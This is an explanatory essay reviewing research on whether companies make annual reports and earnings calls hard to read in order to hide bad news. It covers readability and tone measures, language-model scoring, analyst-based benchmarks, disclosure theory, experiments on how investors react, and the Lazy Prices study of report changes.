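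Polishing only the good news also fits the definition of selective disclosure, because it stresses favourable facts, and the bad news in the example is two points harder to read whichever manager writes the report. It doesn't clearly fit the definition of obfuscation, since the manager has not set out to make anything harder to understand. A regulator's ban on deliberately obscure writing would therefore not cover a manager who edits the good news four times and the bad news once, but a rule that the whole report must be equally clear would. Asay and colleagues also found that managers changed their focus to present poor performance in a positive light, so the reports were not neutral even without deliberate obscurity.

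### Extra disclosure alongside complex accounts

A manager who wants investors to stay confused has little reason to volunteer further information. Yet Guay, Samuels and Taylor (2016) found in *Guiding through the Fog: Financial statement complexity and voluntary disclosure* that companies with complex financial statements publish more of the information that no rule requires. The pattern holds both between companies and within the same company over time. At the truck-parts company, for example, the directors might publish a two-page explanation of the year because they know that few shareholders will work through the 10-K.

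The positive relation was stronger when a company's shares became harder to trade around the time it filed its financial statements, as one would expect if managers step in when investors are struggling. It was also stronger when a company had more outside monitors, so pressure from them may explain some of the apparent helpfulness. Going Concern's *Simplifying Financial Reporting Is Hard* quotes Samuels describing managers as "benevolent, so to speak". She called the positive relation the predominant effect, which leaves room for some managers to behave differently.

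*Do Managers Really Guide Through the Fog?*, a critique of the study, calls its results extensive and robust but raises two problems with treating them as cause and effect. First, 10-Ks became longer and more complex over the same years that voluntary disclosure increased, so the two could have risen together without either affecting the other. Second, a change in the business could cause both. If the truck-parts company bought a rival, its accounts would become more complicated and its directors would have more to announce, even if they never thought about whether shareholders understood the accounts.

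Companies can also tell investors more without being frank. Huang and colleagues studied voluntary annual results releases and found that unusually cheerful ones tended to come before lower profits. A company that adds a cheerful press release to a difficult 10-K has increased its voluntary disclosure, but may have left investors with a less accurate idea of its prospects.

A University of Alabama thesis, *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, found that at later earnings announcements, investors disagreed less about companies that had filed complex 10-Ks than about companies that had filed simpler ones. Information asymmetry was also lower for the companies with complex reports. If complex reports mainly kept investors uninformed, one would expect the opposite. But companies differ in many other ways, and any extra voluntary disclosure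 could have kept investors informed, so the thesis does not settle whether the difficult text helped.

### The plain English rule of 1998

If the facts alone made reports hard to read, a rule about style should do little to make them easier. The SEC adopted such a rule in 1998. In a speech the year before, its chairman, Arthur Levitt, had warned that "too much information can be as much a problem as too little" (quoted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, 2016). The rule applied to the cover page, summary and risk factors section of a prospectus, according to an SEC summary reproduced in IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016).

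At first, companies had to write prospectuses in plain English, but not 10-Ks. The SEC still encouraged plain English in all filings and in communication with shareholders (Loughran and McDonald, 2014, *Regulation and financial disclosure*). Any improvement in 10-Ks was therefore the managers' choice, which makes the 10-K a good place to look for difficulty that companies could have avoided.

Li's median Fog score fell soon after the rule, and Dyer and colleagues also found that 10-Ks became easier to read between 1998 and 2000, which they say was likely a result of the SEC's requirements. The two studies use the same formula and overlap in the companies and years they cover, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Other changes in those years could also have contributed to the improvement, but at least some of the earlier difficulty was probably avoidable.

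Avoidable difficulty may not be deliberate, however. Suppose the lawyers at one company have always written 40-word sentences out of habit, while the directors at another asked for them in order to hide a weak outlook. If both companies respond to the SEC by cutting long sentences in half, both Fog scores will fall. The average improvement is therefore evidence against the view that facts alone make reports hard to read, but it doesn't show whether the long sentences came from habit or concealment. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether companies with something to hide improved less than the others.

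The improvement also didn't last. Readability worsened after 2000, largely because of new text on internal controls, and kept worsening after the SEC extended the plain English rules in 2005 to the regular reports that listed companies file. From 1996 to 2013, passages on risk factors, one of the subjects the original rule had singled out in prospectuses, had a median Fog score of 21.9, which made them slightly harder to read than the median 10-K. The SEC asked for clearer writing but also required companies to cover more subjects, and the added subjects seem to have had the larger effect on readability. IR Impact pointed out that the SEC's 341-page consultation document on company disclosure, published in 2016, contained two sentences on the plain English rules.

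Tucker and Xia (2023), in *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, analysed all the summary prospectuses that mutual funds filed between 2010 and 2020. The SEC requires funds to write these documents, which are meant to be brief accounts of a fund's strategy and risks, for the average investor, yet they were often long and hard to read. Although a fund may have reasons to play down its risks, the difficulty was common across the industry, in documents whose purpose is not to report a bad year. This suggests that much hard financial prose simply reflects how the people who draft these documents write.

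### Evidence that difficult facts do not explain

The link between losses and hard-to-read text is the easiest result to explain without assuming that companies were hiding something. The Fog difference was small, and troubled companies have more to write because they must explain write-downs and control weaknesses and discuss risk at greater length. The polishing that Asay and colleagues observed could also produce such a difference, even if nobody obscured anything.

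These explanations fit less well for the companies that Lo and colleagues studied, which had probably managed their earnings to beat the previous year's. These companies had good news, and managers who want to look good should have made it easy to read, as managers did in the experiment. Instead, their management discussions were harder to read. There is also no obvious reason for such companies to have had unusually large write-downs to explain.

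The best innocent explanation is that some businesses depend heavily on estimates. A bank has to predict how many loans will go bad, a builder has to predict what a half-finished project will cost, and both have to describe how they made the prediction. The same estimates give managers more opportunity to adjust profits, so hard-to-read text and managed earnings could occur together even if the text isn't there to hide the adjustments. Lo and colleagues scored only the management discussion, but that doesn't do much to rule out this explanation. Dyer and colleagues found that text on fair value, controls and risk was spread across all the major sections of the 10-K, so part of what looks like managers' own prose is there because of a rule.

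Li's result on stock options is also hard to explain by the difficulty of the facts. Accounting rules do not require companies to explain short-lived profits more obscurely when their executives hold more unused options, though fast-growing companies may have both generous options and complicated businesses. The wording of press releases is even harder to explain innocently, because no rule makes a company write more cheerfully than its figures justify.

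## Whether readability and tone scores detect concealment

Li, Lo and colleagues, and Dyer and colleagues all measured difficulty with the Fog index, so a fault in the index would weaken the evidence on both sides. Accounting researchers adopted it before anyone had established that it worked on financial documents, and the SEC considered using it to find badly written filings. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, concluded that it suits such documents poorly. They accept that sentence length is a reasonable measure, though it's hard to calculate accurately in a 10-K. A program that treats every full stop as the end of a sentence will find three sentences in "Sales rose by 21.5% in the U.S." They object mainly to the index's count of long words.

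### Long words that every investor knows

The words of three or more syllables that appear most often in annual reports include "financial", "company", "interest", "agreement", "operating" and "period", according to Loughran and McDonald (2020), in *Textual Analysis in Finance*. Nobody who owns shares needs to look these up. Take two invented sentences of 15 words each:

- "The company agreed to pay interest on its operating loan for the whole financial period."
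- "Holders can put the notes at par if the swap spread tops the agreed cap."

The first has five complex words and a Fog score of about 19, which makes it "unreadable" on Li's scale. The second has none and scores 6, so a 12-year-old should be able to follow it. The second means that lenders can demand their money back at face value if the gap between certain interest rates grows too wide.

Kim, Wang and Zhang tried to fix the index in 2019, as Loughran and McDonald recount. They counted 2,028 long words that investors could be expected to know, such as "acquisition" and "auditor", as if each had two syllables. The average score of annual reports fell from 19.69 to 12.96, which moves the typical report, with its text unchanged, from unreadable to ideal on Li's scale.

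Studies of obfuscation compare companies with each other, so counting "company" and "financial" as complex wouldn't affect the comparison if every company used them equally often, because all scores would rise by the same amount. But the words used to describe a bad year are longer than those used for a good one. "Impairment", "litigation", "restructuring" and "bankruptcy" all count as complex, while "growth", "profit", "record" and "strong" do not. A loss can therefore raise the score even if nobody is hiding anything and no reader is confused. The gap Li found between loss-making and profitable companies was small enough that a few pages on impairment could account for it. Lo and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem, because their companies had good news to report.

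Using several readability formulas adds little to using one. Loughran and McDonald compared six traditional formulas on 165,079 annual reports and found that their scores were very closely related. The correlation between the Fog index and the Flesch index, for example, was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Some difficult vocabulary also seems to help readers. In the 2014 study, share prices were less volatile and analysts' forecasts more accurate after reports that used more financial jargon. A precise term may be hard for a beginner but still be the quickest way to tell an analyst what happened.

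### File size

Loughran and McDonald proposed the file size of a company's SEC filing as a substitute. They define readability as the effective communication of information that bears on a company's value, and reason that investors must work harder to find such information in a larger file. Anyone can look up the size without counting syllables or splitting text into sentences. They tested the measure on more than 66,000 filings, according to Quartz's *The fatter a company’s annual report, the shakier its stock price*. In a summary on a Harvard Law School site, they report that, after adjustment for other features, larger files were associated with more volatile share prices after filing, larger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts.

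Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), however, warned in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability* that a vast amount of the variation in 10-K file size over time had nothing to do with the text. Web formatting code, data tags and embedded PDFs all add to file size, according to a set of teaching notes, *NLP in Finance and Accounting (IV)* (2022). Loughran and McDonald reply that they chose total file size for convenience, and that it is highly correlated with the size after extraneous material is removed. Their own figures show a weaker correlation with word count, 0.68 on a logarithmic scale, which means that each accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other.

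A more serious objection is that file size also measures how large and complicated a company is. If the truck-parts company bought a rival, its file would grow. Its share price would also become harder to predict, even if the report were perfectly clear, because nobody would know whether the two businesses would work well together. In 2014 Loughran and McDonald thought their results were not simply due to the complexity of companies. By 2020 they were arguing that readability scores in general partly reflect a company's complexity, and that researchers would do better to measure that complexity directly.

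The researchers who proposed file size as a measure of readability have since developed a way to measure how complicated a company's business is. *Measuring Firm Complexity*, published in 2024, starts from 374 words that signal a complicated business, such as "subsidiaries", "lease" and "foreign", and uses a statistical method to discard the less useful ones. One of its tests is whether the words predict audit fees, since auditors charge more for complicated clients. So the researchers now put more weight on what the company is like than on how its managers write. File size may be a fair guide to how much work a reader faces, but it can't show whether managers made the report harder to read than necessary.

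### The Bog index

Bonsall and colleagues proposed a score that comes closer to unnecessary difficulty. Their Bog index comes from StyleWriter, a commercial program for editing English, and has three parts:

Bog = Sentence Bog + Word Bog − Pep

Sentence Bog is the square of the average sentence length in words, divided by 35, the program's limit for sentence length. An average of 20 words gives 400 / 35, or about 11. An average of 40 gives about 46, so doubling the length quadruples Sentence Bog. Word Bog covers difficult words and faults of style, such as passive verbs, and adjusts for the length of the text. Pep lowers the score for livelier writing.

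The Bog index rates more than 200,000 words from 0 to 4 by how familiar they are. "Company", "financial" and "interest" all get 0, which avoids the Fog index's most obvious fault of counting familiar long words as difficult. The Bog index also counts things that a writer can change without changing the facts. Even when accounting rules require a company to write about impairment, it can write "we decided" instead of "a decision was made". Bonsall and colleagues tested the index in controlled experiments and against a regulatory change that affected the readability of prospectuses.

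Loughran and McDonald are unconvinced by the program. It gives "approximately" and "generally" a middling difficulty of 2, although both appear millions of times in annual reports and wouldn't trouble a typical reader. The words it rates hardest include "alpinist" and "arioso", a kind of operatic solo. In four years of 10-Ks, "alpinist" never appeared, and "arioso" appeared nine times, always as the name of one company's filters. Because the program is proprietary, other researchers can't see exactly how it calculates a score.

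A report can also follow advice on good style without telling the reader anything useful. The SEC's plain English handbook recommends personal pronouns, and General Electric's 10-K for 2016 used "we" 833 times, including three times in one sentence about being a leader in its industries. Asay and colleagues nevertheless counted pronouns as a sign of clarity in the readability measure for their experiment with managers, so good news may have scored as more readable partly because managers wrote "we" more often.

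### Missing numbers

Most of these studies delete the figures from a text before scoring it. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, included them. They began with 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles that were not about company results, because the journalists had no reason to hide a company's performance. Sentences with numbers were about one word longer than sentences without, but had about 12% fewer complex words, and their Fog scores were almost four points lower. This is because figures can replace long words, as when a writer says "Sales fell 22% to $31 million" instead of "Sales experienced a considerable deterioration."

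Management discussions in 77,144 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2017 also tended to have lower Fog scores the more numbers they contained, with a correlation of −0.45. Siano and Wysocki then repeated Li's test of whether profitable companies write more readable reports. Their first result was similar to Li's, with a Fog score about 0.08 lower for a company whose operating profit was higher by 10% of its assets. The difference shrank to 0.05 when they accounted for how many numbers each discussion contained.

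After this adjustment, almost two thirds of the link between profits and readability remained in the annual reports, and it was still clearly significant in the test closest to Li's. Siano and Wysocki's description of the link as "largely insignificant" is therefore too strong for the annual reports. It fits their sample of 20,154 quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993 better, because the link between profits and Fog scores there disappeared once they counted the numbers. The link between profits and the Bog index in annual reports also shrank by about a fifth, so the better score has part of the same problem.

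This suggests that some of the apparent fogginess of bad reports is only a shortage of figures. That doesn't clear managers, because leaving out figures can itself be a way to play down bad news. The truck-parts company's shareholders would learn more from "22%" than from shorter words. Siano and Wysocki accept that they can't tell whether numbers cause simpler language or whether managers decide on both together. Their result fits Dyer and colleagues' finding that loss-making companies used fewer names, dates and amounts. The missing amounts are a better reason to criticise such a company than the long words, though the amounts may be in the accounts a few pages later.

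### Tone and the wrong dictionary

Early studies of tone had a similar problem with vocabulary. Many used negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a general list built for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied the list to 50,115 annual reports and found that 73.8% of the words counted as negative were not usually negative in finance. These included "tax", "cost", "capital", "board" and "foreign". The list also included "vice", so mentioning vice-presidents made a report's tone score more negative.

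Some of these mistakes only add noise. "Tax" appears in nearly every report, so counting it as negative makes a real pattern harder to see but doesn't create a false one. Words like "mine", "cancer" and "crude" cause a worse problem because they are common in particular industries. A company with a successful cancer drug would seem pessimistic, and a researcher could mistake a difference between drug makers and banks for a difference in honesty.

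Loughran and McDonald built a list of negative words for finance, which Efretuei later used on British reports. It includes "misstatement", "restated" and "felony", which the Harvard list lacks. They added five more lists, for positive words, uncertainty, litigation, strong modal words (such as "must") and weak modal words (such as "might"). They used both negative lists to sort companies into fifths by the proportion of negative words in their reports. Companies that used more negative words had clearly lower share returns around the filing date when sorted with the new list, but the Harvard list showed no pattern.

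The advantage depends partly on how one counts. A raw count lets the commonest words dominate: "loss" appeared 1.79 million times in the sample and "aggravates" ten times. Loughran and McDonald also tried giving each word a weight:

Weight = [(1 + log *t*) / (1 + log *a*)] × log(*N* / *d*)

Here *t* is how often the word appears in a report, *a* is the report's average word count, *N* is the number of reports and *d* is the number that contain the word. The logarithm of *t* stops a word that appears 100 times from counting 100 times as much as a word that appears once. The last term gives rare words more weight. "Loss" is in more than 90% of reports, so its last term is at most about 0.1. With these weights, the two lists generally gave similar results.

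Later work also favoured finance-specific word lists over other general tools. Larocco (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)*, describes a study of more than 77,000 10-Ks that found Diction, a widely used program, unsuitable for measuring tone in business documents. The same doubt applies to any study that uses general word lists to score environmental reports for "certainty" or "optimism".

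Even a good word list doesn't measure concealment. A company that hides its losses uses fewer negative words than one that writes about them frankly, so its tone score looks like that of a company with nothing to hide. Positive words are ambiguous too, because managers often use them to soften bad news or negate them, as in "did not benefit". Huang and colleagues therefore had to estimate how positive a release should be before they could judge whether it was too positive.

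### Scoring with language models

A word list ignores word order, so it can barely distinguish "We cut solvent waste by 12%" from "We aim to lead the industry in cutting solvent waste." A language model, a program trained to predict text, takes the surrounding words into account. Researchers can train one further on sentences that people have labelled, then check its labels against human judgement sentence by sentence.

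In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler and colleagues (2022) trained a model called ClimateBERT on thousands of sentences about climate risk. They used it to sort the disclosures of companies that had publicly backed the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international body that set out what companies should report. They concluded that the backing was mostly cheap talk, and that companies reported mainly the less important kinds of information. A word list could count how often a report mentions climate, but could not easily show which recommendation a paragraph addresses. Here the model detects selective disclosure, in which the published paragraphs may be perfectly clear but others are missing. Its results don't show whether a company left out its plans or never had any.

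Newer models score whole reports. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, for example, measure how much of a report a language model can remove. *It's Complicated*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a tool that Sara Toynbee, an accounting professor at the University of Texas, devised to score how complicated a business is. Traditional measures, such as the number of business segments, miss complications in a company's operations, risks and financing. A good score for these would help researchers estimate how difficult an honest report should be. But Toynbee defines complexity as how hard it is to understand a company's finances from the information in its reports. If managers write an obscure report about a simple business, the tool may score the business as complicated. Researchers who adjust for that score would then remove some of the obfuscation along with the difficulty that comes from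 the business itself.

### Analysts as a yardstick

Bushee, Gow and Taylor used securities analysts' language, rather than the company's own text, as their benchmark. They took it from earnings calls, the telephone conferences where managers present quarterly results and then answer analysts' questions. Analysts discuss the same business on the same day, and they have reasons to seek out and pass on useful information. If they also use complicated language, the business is probably complicated, but if only the managers do, there is probably another cause.

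The study covers 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011. For each one, Bushee and colleagues calculated separate Fog scores for the managers' prepared presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' language. They then used a regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how managers' Fog normally rises with analysts' Fog and with other signs of a complicated business:

Managers' Fog = amount expected from analysts' Fog and the business + remainder

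They call the expected amount the information component and the rest the obfuscation component. In an invented example that leaves out the other signs, the regression gives managers an expected Fog of 4 plus three quarters of the analysts' Fog.

| Company | Analysts' Fog | Expected managers' Fog | Actual managers' Fog | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck parts | 12 | 13 | 17 | +4 |
| Drug developer | 16 | 16 | 17 | +1 |
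| Airline | 12 | 13 | 11 | −2 |

The truck-parts and drug executives have the same Fog score. But the drug company's analysts also use difficult language, so most of its executives' complexity counts as information. The truck-parts company's analysts ask plain questions, and its executives' answers score four points higher than expected.

Bushee and colleagues next checked whether the two parts were associated with information asymmetry. They estimated it with the Amihud measure of illiquidity, which is how much a share price moves for each dollar traded. If a modest purchase raises the price sharply, one likely reason is that sellers fear the buyer knows something they don't.

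Before Bushee and colleagues split the Fog scores into information and obfuscation components, higher Fog in managers' presentations was associated with more information asymmetry, but higher Fog in their answers was associated with less. After the split, a larger information component was associated with less asymmetry in both parts of the call, and a larger obfuscation component with more. At median values, obfuscation was associated with a fall in liquidity of as much as 12%, according to a CFA Institute digest of the study.

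The opposite signs explain why a raw Fog score can be unhelpful. Suppose each Fog point that comes from information reduces illiquidity by 2%, and each point that comes from obfuscation raises it by 3%. If managers add three points of information and two of obfuscation, the Fog score rises by five, but the two effects cancel out and illiquidity does not change. A researcher with only the total score would conclude that difficult language doesn't affect illiquidity.

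The results held when Bushee and colleagues controlled for jargon, tone, the length of the call and prior information asymmetry. They also held for changes over time in the same manager's language, so they don't just reflect some executives always speaking badly. Placebo tests that used random days without a call, the dates of other calls, or the language of a different company's call also supported the results.

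However, the remainder measures intent only if the analysts' language reflects how difficult the facts are, including facts that only the managers know. If a lawsuit arrived the night before and the analysts haven't heard about it, their questions will be simple, and an honest explanation will count as obfuscation. Analysts may also pick up the managers' obscure phrases when they ask about them, in which case some obfuscation would count as information.

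Bushee and colleagues point out that mixing up the two components would make opposite results harder to find, so such errors can't be very large. This is a good answer to the worry that information has leaked into the obfuscation component or the reverse, but it doesn't deal with explanations that are merely poor. A finance director who gets lost in the details of a new contract will also raise the obfuscation component and confuse investors, without meaning to hide anything. Trouble at the company could even cause both the higher obfuscation component and the confusion, if a customer's bankruptcy is hard to explain and also makes investors unsure whom to trade with.

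A follow-up study makes intentional obfuscation more plausible. Huang and Bushee (2019), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, found that a larger obfuscation component tended to come before weaker earnings growth, and a larger information component before stronger growth. Managers often have some idea of how the next year will go, and those who expect a poor one have more reason to be obscure. But they may also have more complicated problems to explain, so the finding doesn't prove intent.

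### Accusing a company

A high Fog score, a large file or even a high Bog score wouldn't be enough for a regulator to prove that the truck-parts company had hidden its loss of customers, because an honest company could have all three after a complicated year if its lawyer relied on standard wording. A favourable tone score wouldn't be enough either, unless the regulator could also show that the company's results didn't justify the tone.

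Huang and colleagues' abnormal tone and Bushee and colleagues' remainder are more useful because each compares what managers wrote or said with an estimate of what the facts justified. They can help show that concealment is more common among companies with certain incentives or prospects, but they are much weaker evidence about any one company. Abnormal tone includes a lot of chance variation, so a single cheerful release could easily be due to chance. Even wording associated with fraud can come from someone who knows nothing about it. In an experiment that Loughran and McDonald describe, researchers added negative words linked to fraud to a finance chief's memo and had some participants draft a management discussion from it. Those participants carried the cues into their own text without realising it.

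To accuse a particular company of concealment, the regulator would need evidence beyond the scores, such as an earlier draft that said "two large customers left" and a director's message asking to make that sentence less clear.

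## Whether readers miss what is hard to read

Even if a regulator found that earlier draft and the director's message, shareholders would have lost little if they had read the obscure sentence and guessed why it was obscure. In theory, they have a reason to guess, because if only companies with bad news write obscurely, an obscure report is itself a sign of bad news. This is a version of the unravelling argument, which the economists Grossman and Milgrom used in separate 1981 papers to explain why it is hard to profit from keeping quiet.

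Suppose five companies have shares worth $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10, and each knows its own value. Investors learn a company's value if it writes clearly, but if it writes obscurely they learn only that the report is obscure. When all five write obscurely, investors pay the average, $6, for each. The $8 and $10 companies would be valued more highly if they wrote clearly, so they do. Investors now value the remaining obscure companies at $4, the average of $2, $4 and $6. The $6 company therefore writes clearly too, which lowers the average to $3, so the $4 company does the same. Only the $2 company still writes obscurely, and it gains nothing because investors have worked out what it's worth.

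The argument assumes that every company could write clearly. Suppose there are five more companies, also worth $2 to $10, whose affairs are too complicated for a simple report. Investors can't tell them apart from companies that are hiding something. If the original $2 and $4 companies also write obscurely, investors pay the average value of all seven obscure companies, about $5.14. Both weak companies are better off than if they had written clearly, and the unravelling stops there because the original $6 company would lose by joining them. Nobody in this example is careless, and investors pay the right price on average. But the two weak companies are overpriced, while the strong companies that couldn't write simply are underpriced. Dyer and colleagues' evidence suggests that many reports are hard to read because the facts are difficult. If so, other companies can more easily hide bad news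 among them.

The argument also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from obscure writing. Suppose that only the first company, worth $2, writes obscurely. Half the investors take it for an average company worth $6, while the other half realise it is worth $2. If both halves influence the share price equally, it settles near $4, twice what it should be.

### A laboratory test

Companies may have innocent reasons for writing complicated reports, so it is hard to tell from those reports whether readers are suspicious enough. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) removed those reasons with a laboratory game. In each of 30 rounds, a computer randomly paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully but could choose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. The computer then filled the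 report with positive and negative numbers that added up to the secret number. A secret 3 could appear as "3", or as "7, −4, 9, −6, −3, 8, −10, 2". The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and both knew this.

The 294 participants sent reports of five numbers or fewer less than half the time, even in the later rounds. If the unravelling argument held, every sender with a number above 1 would have sent a simple report. Most senders with a 1 or a 2 chose the full 20 numbers, while most with a 9 or a 10 chose a single number.

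Senders benefited from hiding low numbers because receivers guessed too high, by an average of 1.2 when the secret number was 1 and 0.9 when it was 2. Some of this error was unavoidable, since 1 was the lowest possible guess and any wrong guess about a 1 had to be too high. But receivers also guessed too high when senders hid middling numbers in long reports. Jin and colleagues modelled receivers who were perfectly rational apart from making arithmetic mistakes, and the model did not reproduce this.

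Most receivers understood the senders' strategy. After the game, Jin and colleagues asked participants for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Their answers averaged 2.5, below the true average of 3.6, so as a group they were more suspicious than they needed to be. Only 12.6% counted as naive, meaning that they put the average too high. Yet while playing, participants had guessed 4.2 on average for the same reports.

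Jin and colleagues' other explanation is overconfidence. They gave some participants a test of four sums, each with 20 numbers, and about a third thought they had got more right than they had. A receiver who hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7 should doubt the answer, because senders with a 7 seldom send long reports, but one who trusts their arithmetic will guess 7 anyway. Naivety at the measured rate was not enough to make the model match the high guesses for middling numbers, but adding overconfidence was.

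The participants learned the true number after every round, and receivers' mistakes became somewhat smaller, but senders with low numbers kept sending long reports. Receivers seem to learn more easily how to interpret silence. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which senders could withhold their number altogether. Without immediate feedback, senders tended to reveal good numbers and withhold bad ones, because receivers weren't sceptical enough. With immediate and repeated feedback, behaviour moved towards what the unravelling argument predicts.

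The experiment's participants were all 25 or younger, played for small sums and had a minute to do arithmetic. An investor can take a week over an annual report or pay someone else to read it, and a few skilled traders may be enough to correct a price. But the experiment shows one way obscurity can mislead even people who know it is suspicious, because a shareholder who thinks they have understood a difficult passage has no reason to ask why it was difficult.

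### Complicated good news

Companies sometimes need a long report to convey good news, unlike the senders in the laboratory. A battery maker with a promising design may have to describe the battery's chemistry before an expert will believe the design works. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, Aghamolla and Smith model a manager who can use complexity either to explain or to confuse.

The manager can issue one of three kinds of report. Everyone can understand a simple report, but it leaves out detail, so it may not reveal what the company is worth. An informative complex report reveals the value, but only to skilled investors. An obfuscated report is equally hard to read and padded with irrelevant material, so even skilled investors may learn nothing from it. Unskilled investors can tell that a report is complex, but not whether it is informative or obfuscated.

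In the paper's example, half the investors are skilled. A simple report reveals the value 30% of the time, and an obfuscated one reveals it to skilled investors 30% of the time. A randomly chosen investor therefore has a 30% chance of learning the value from the simple report, a 50% chance from the informative complex report and a 15% chance from the obfuscated one.

A manager with excellent news wants as many investors as possible to learn it, so they write the informative complex report. One with terrible news wants as few as possible to learn it and obfuscates. When the news is in between, the manager writes simply. Managers with moderately bad news don't obfuscate, even though it would dull the reaction further, because skilled investors can recognise padding and know that managers with terrible news use it. Those investors would think the company was doing worse than it is.

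As in the example of the ten companies, obfuscation persists in Aghamolla and Smith's model only because some managers have no choice about how to write. The model always has an equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) in which simple reports lower the share price on average and complex ones raise it. It can also have one in which complex reports lower the price, if simple reports convey nearly as much information as informative complex ones.

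The main prediction is that complexity follows a U-shape, high for companies with very good or very bad news and lower in between. Aghamolla and Smith sorted quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved when the company announced them. Average complexity was higher at both ends than in the middle on four measures, including the Fog index. The differences were small, and every group's Fog score was close to 19.6. The share price is also an imperfect measure of how good the news was, because obscure text may have affected it. Still, a U-shape would help explain why Li found such a weak link between profits and Fog scores, because the hard-to-read reports at the two ends would partly cancel each other out in a comparison that assumes complexity falls steadily as news improves.

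### How investors react to hard text

A reader can find the bad news in a report and still react too little to it. *Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability* (Rennekamp, 2012) reports an experiment in which small investors judged a company from an easier or harder version of a disclosure. The easier version changed their valuations more, raising them when the news was good and lowering them when it was bad.

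Rennekamp attributes this to processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. Readers unconsciously take that feeling as a sign that they can rely on the text. Hard text therefore helps a company with bad news, because investors trust the report less and so give its bad news less weight. For the same reason, managers benefit from making only the good news easier to read, which is what managers did in the experiment by Asay, Libby and Rennekamp. Investors who had received the easier text revised their valuations to be less extreme when Rennekamp made them aware that readability can vary.

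But real investors have other sources. In *Disclosure Readability and the Sensitivity of Investors' Valuation Judgments to Outside Information* (2017), Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp asked 203 people to assess a fictional sporting-goods company from a press release about its latest quarter. Sales were up 6.6% and net income 5.8%, but earnings had fallen short of the company's own guidance. Every version of the release gave the same figures, but only half followed SEC advice such as using short sentences, active verbs and descriptive headings. Participants could open three comments from analysts or the media, which were either all favourable or all unfavourable. They then rated the company's value from 1 to 11.

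| Press release | Average rating, favourable comments | Average rating, unfavourable comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 6.90 | 6.80 |
| Hard to read | 6.91 | 6.10 |

Unfavourable comments lowered the average rating by 0.81 when the release was hard to read, but by only 0.10 when it was easy. Participants who read the harder release felt less comfortable evaluating the company, and outside opinion influenced their judgement more. So a company that writes obscurely to hide a poor quarter makes investors more receptive to anyone who says it was poor. This at least partly defeats the purpose, although less so for a small company that no analyst follows.

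The 75 participants who opened none of the comments also rated the company lower after reading the harder release. In Rennekamp's earlier study, hard text softened the reaction to bad news, but the news here was mixed. Managers with mixed results need investors to believe their account of why things will improve, and a hard-to-read account is less convincing. Hard-to-read text may therefore help a company most when it has no good case to make.

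Investors who received the clear release gave much the same rating whether the outside comments were favourable or not, which suggests that they relied too heavily on the company's own account. A plain-English rule could therefore make shareholders both better informed and easier to persuade.

Professional investors may cope better with difficult language. Huang and Bushee studied this on earnings calls, where obfuscation tends to come before weaker earnings growth and informative complexity before stronger growth. In the version of their study published in 2024, they report that analysts adjusted their forecasts correctly for both. Investors also recognised obfuscation during the call, and share prices fell accordingly, but they missed the good news signalled by informative complexity, and prices rose only later.

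In that setting, the companies that lose from difficult language are honest ones with complicated good news, at least for a while. The delay disappeared when buy-side investors, who manage money for funds and similar clients, asked questions on the call. An analyst on a call who doesn't understand an answer can ask again, and everyone hears whether the manager avoids the question. Readers of a written report don't have that chance.

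### Changes of wording that investors overlook

Readers can also miss information that is easy to read. In February 2010 Baxter International, an American medical products company, filed its annual report for 2009. In the previous year's report, Baxter had warned that "additional charges" might be needed for Colleague, its line of infusion pumps. It now warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The new report mentioned the pump almost three times as often and used the word "recall" 50% more. The share price did not react. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported first that the US Food and Drug Administration was tightening its rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

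Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, looked for the same pattern in the annual and quarterly reports of US listed companies from 1995 to 2014. They compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. One of these, the Jaccard measure, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either, so a score of 1 means the texts use exactly the same words. Suppose the truck-parts company wrote last year, "We expect our largest customers to renew," and writes this year, "We expect some large customers to leave." The sentences share four of ten distinct words, so the score is 0.4.

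Cohen and colleagues then calculated the return from buying shares in the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and short-selling the fifth whose reports had changed most. (A short-seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls.) After adjustment for standard risk factors, this strategy earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month over the following year, or up to 7% a year. The gains kept growing for up to 18 months and did not reverse, so the low returns of the companies that had changed their reports don't look like a temporary overreaction.

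The abstract gives a much larger figure, up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, which is the return from sorting companies only by changes in their risk factors section. This estimate is imprecise. Its *t*-statistic of 2.76 implies that the true monthly return could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3.2%. It is also the most striking of the results for several sections and kinds of change (changes to wording about lawsuits gave 0.71% a month), so the overall figure is a better guide.

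The changes predicted lower profits, more bankruptcies and results that fell short of analysts' forecasts, so analysts had missed them as well. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. The positive ones came before higher returns. Yet on average share prices did not move when companies filed the changed reports, only months later, when the information in them came out in some other way.

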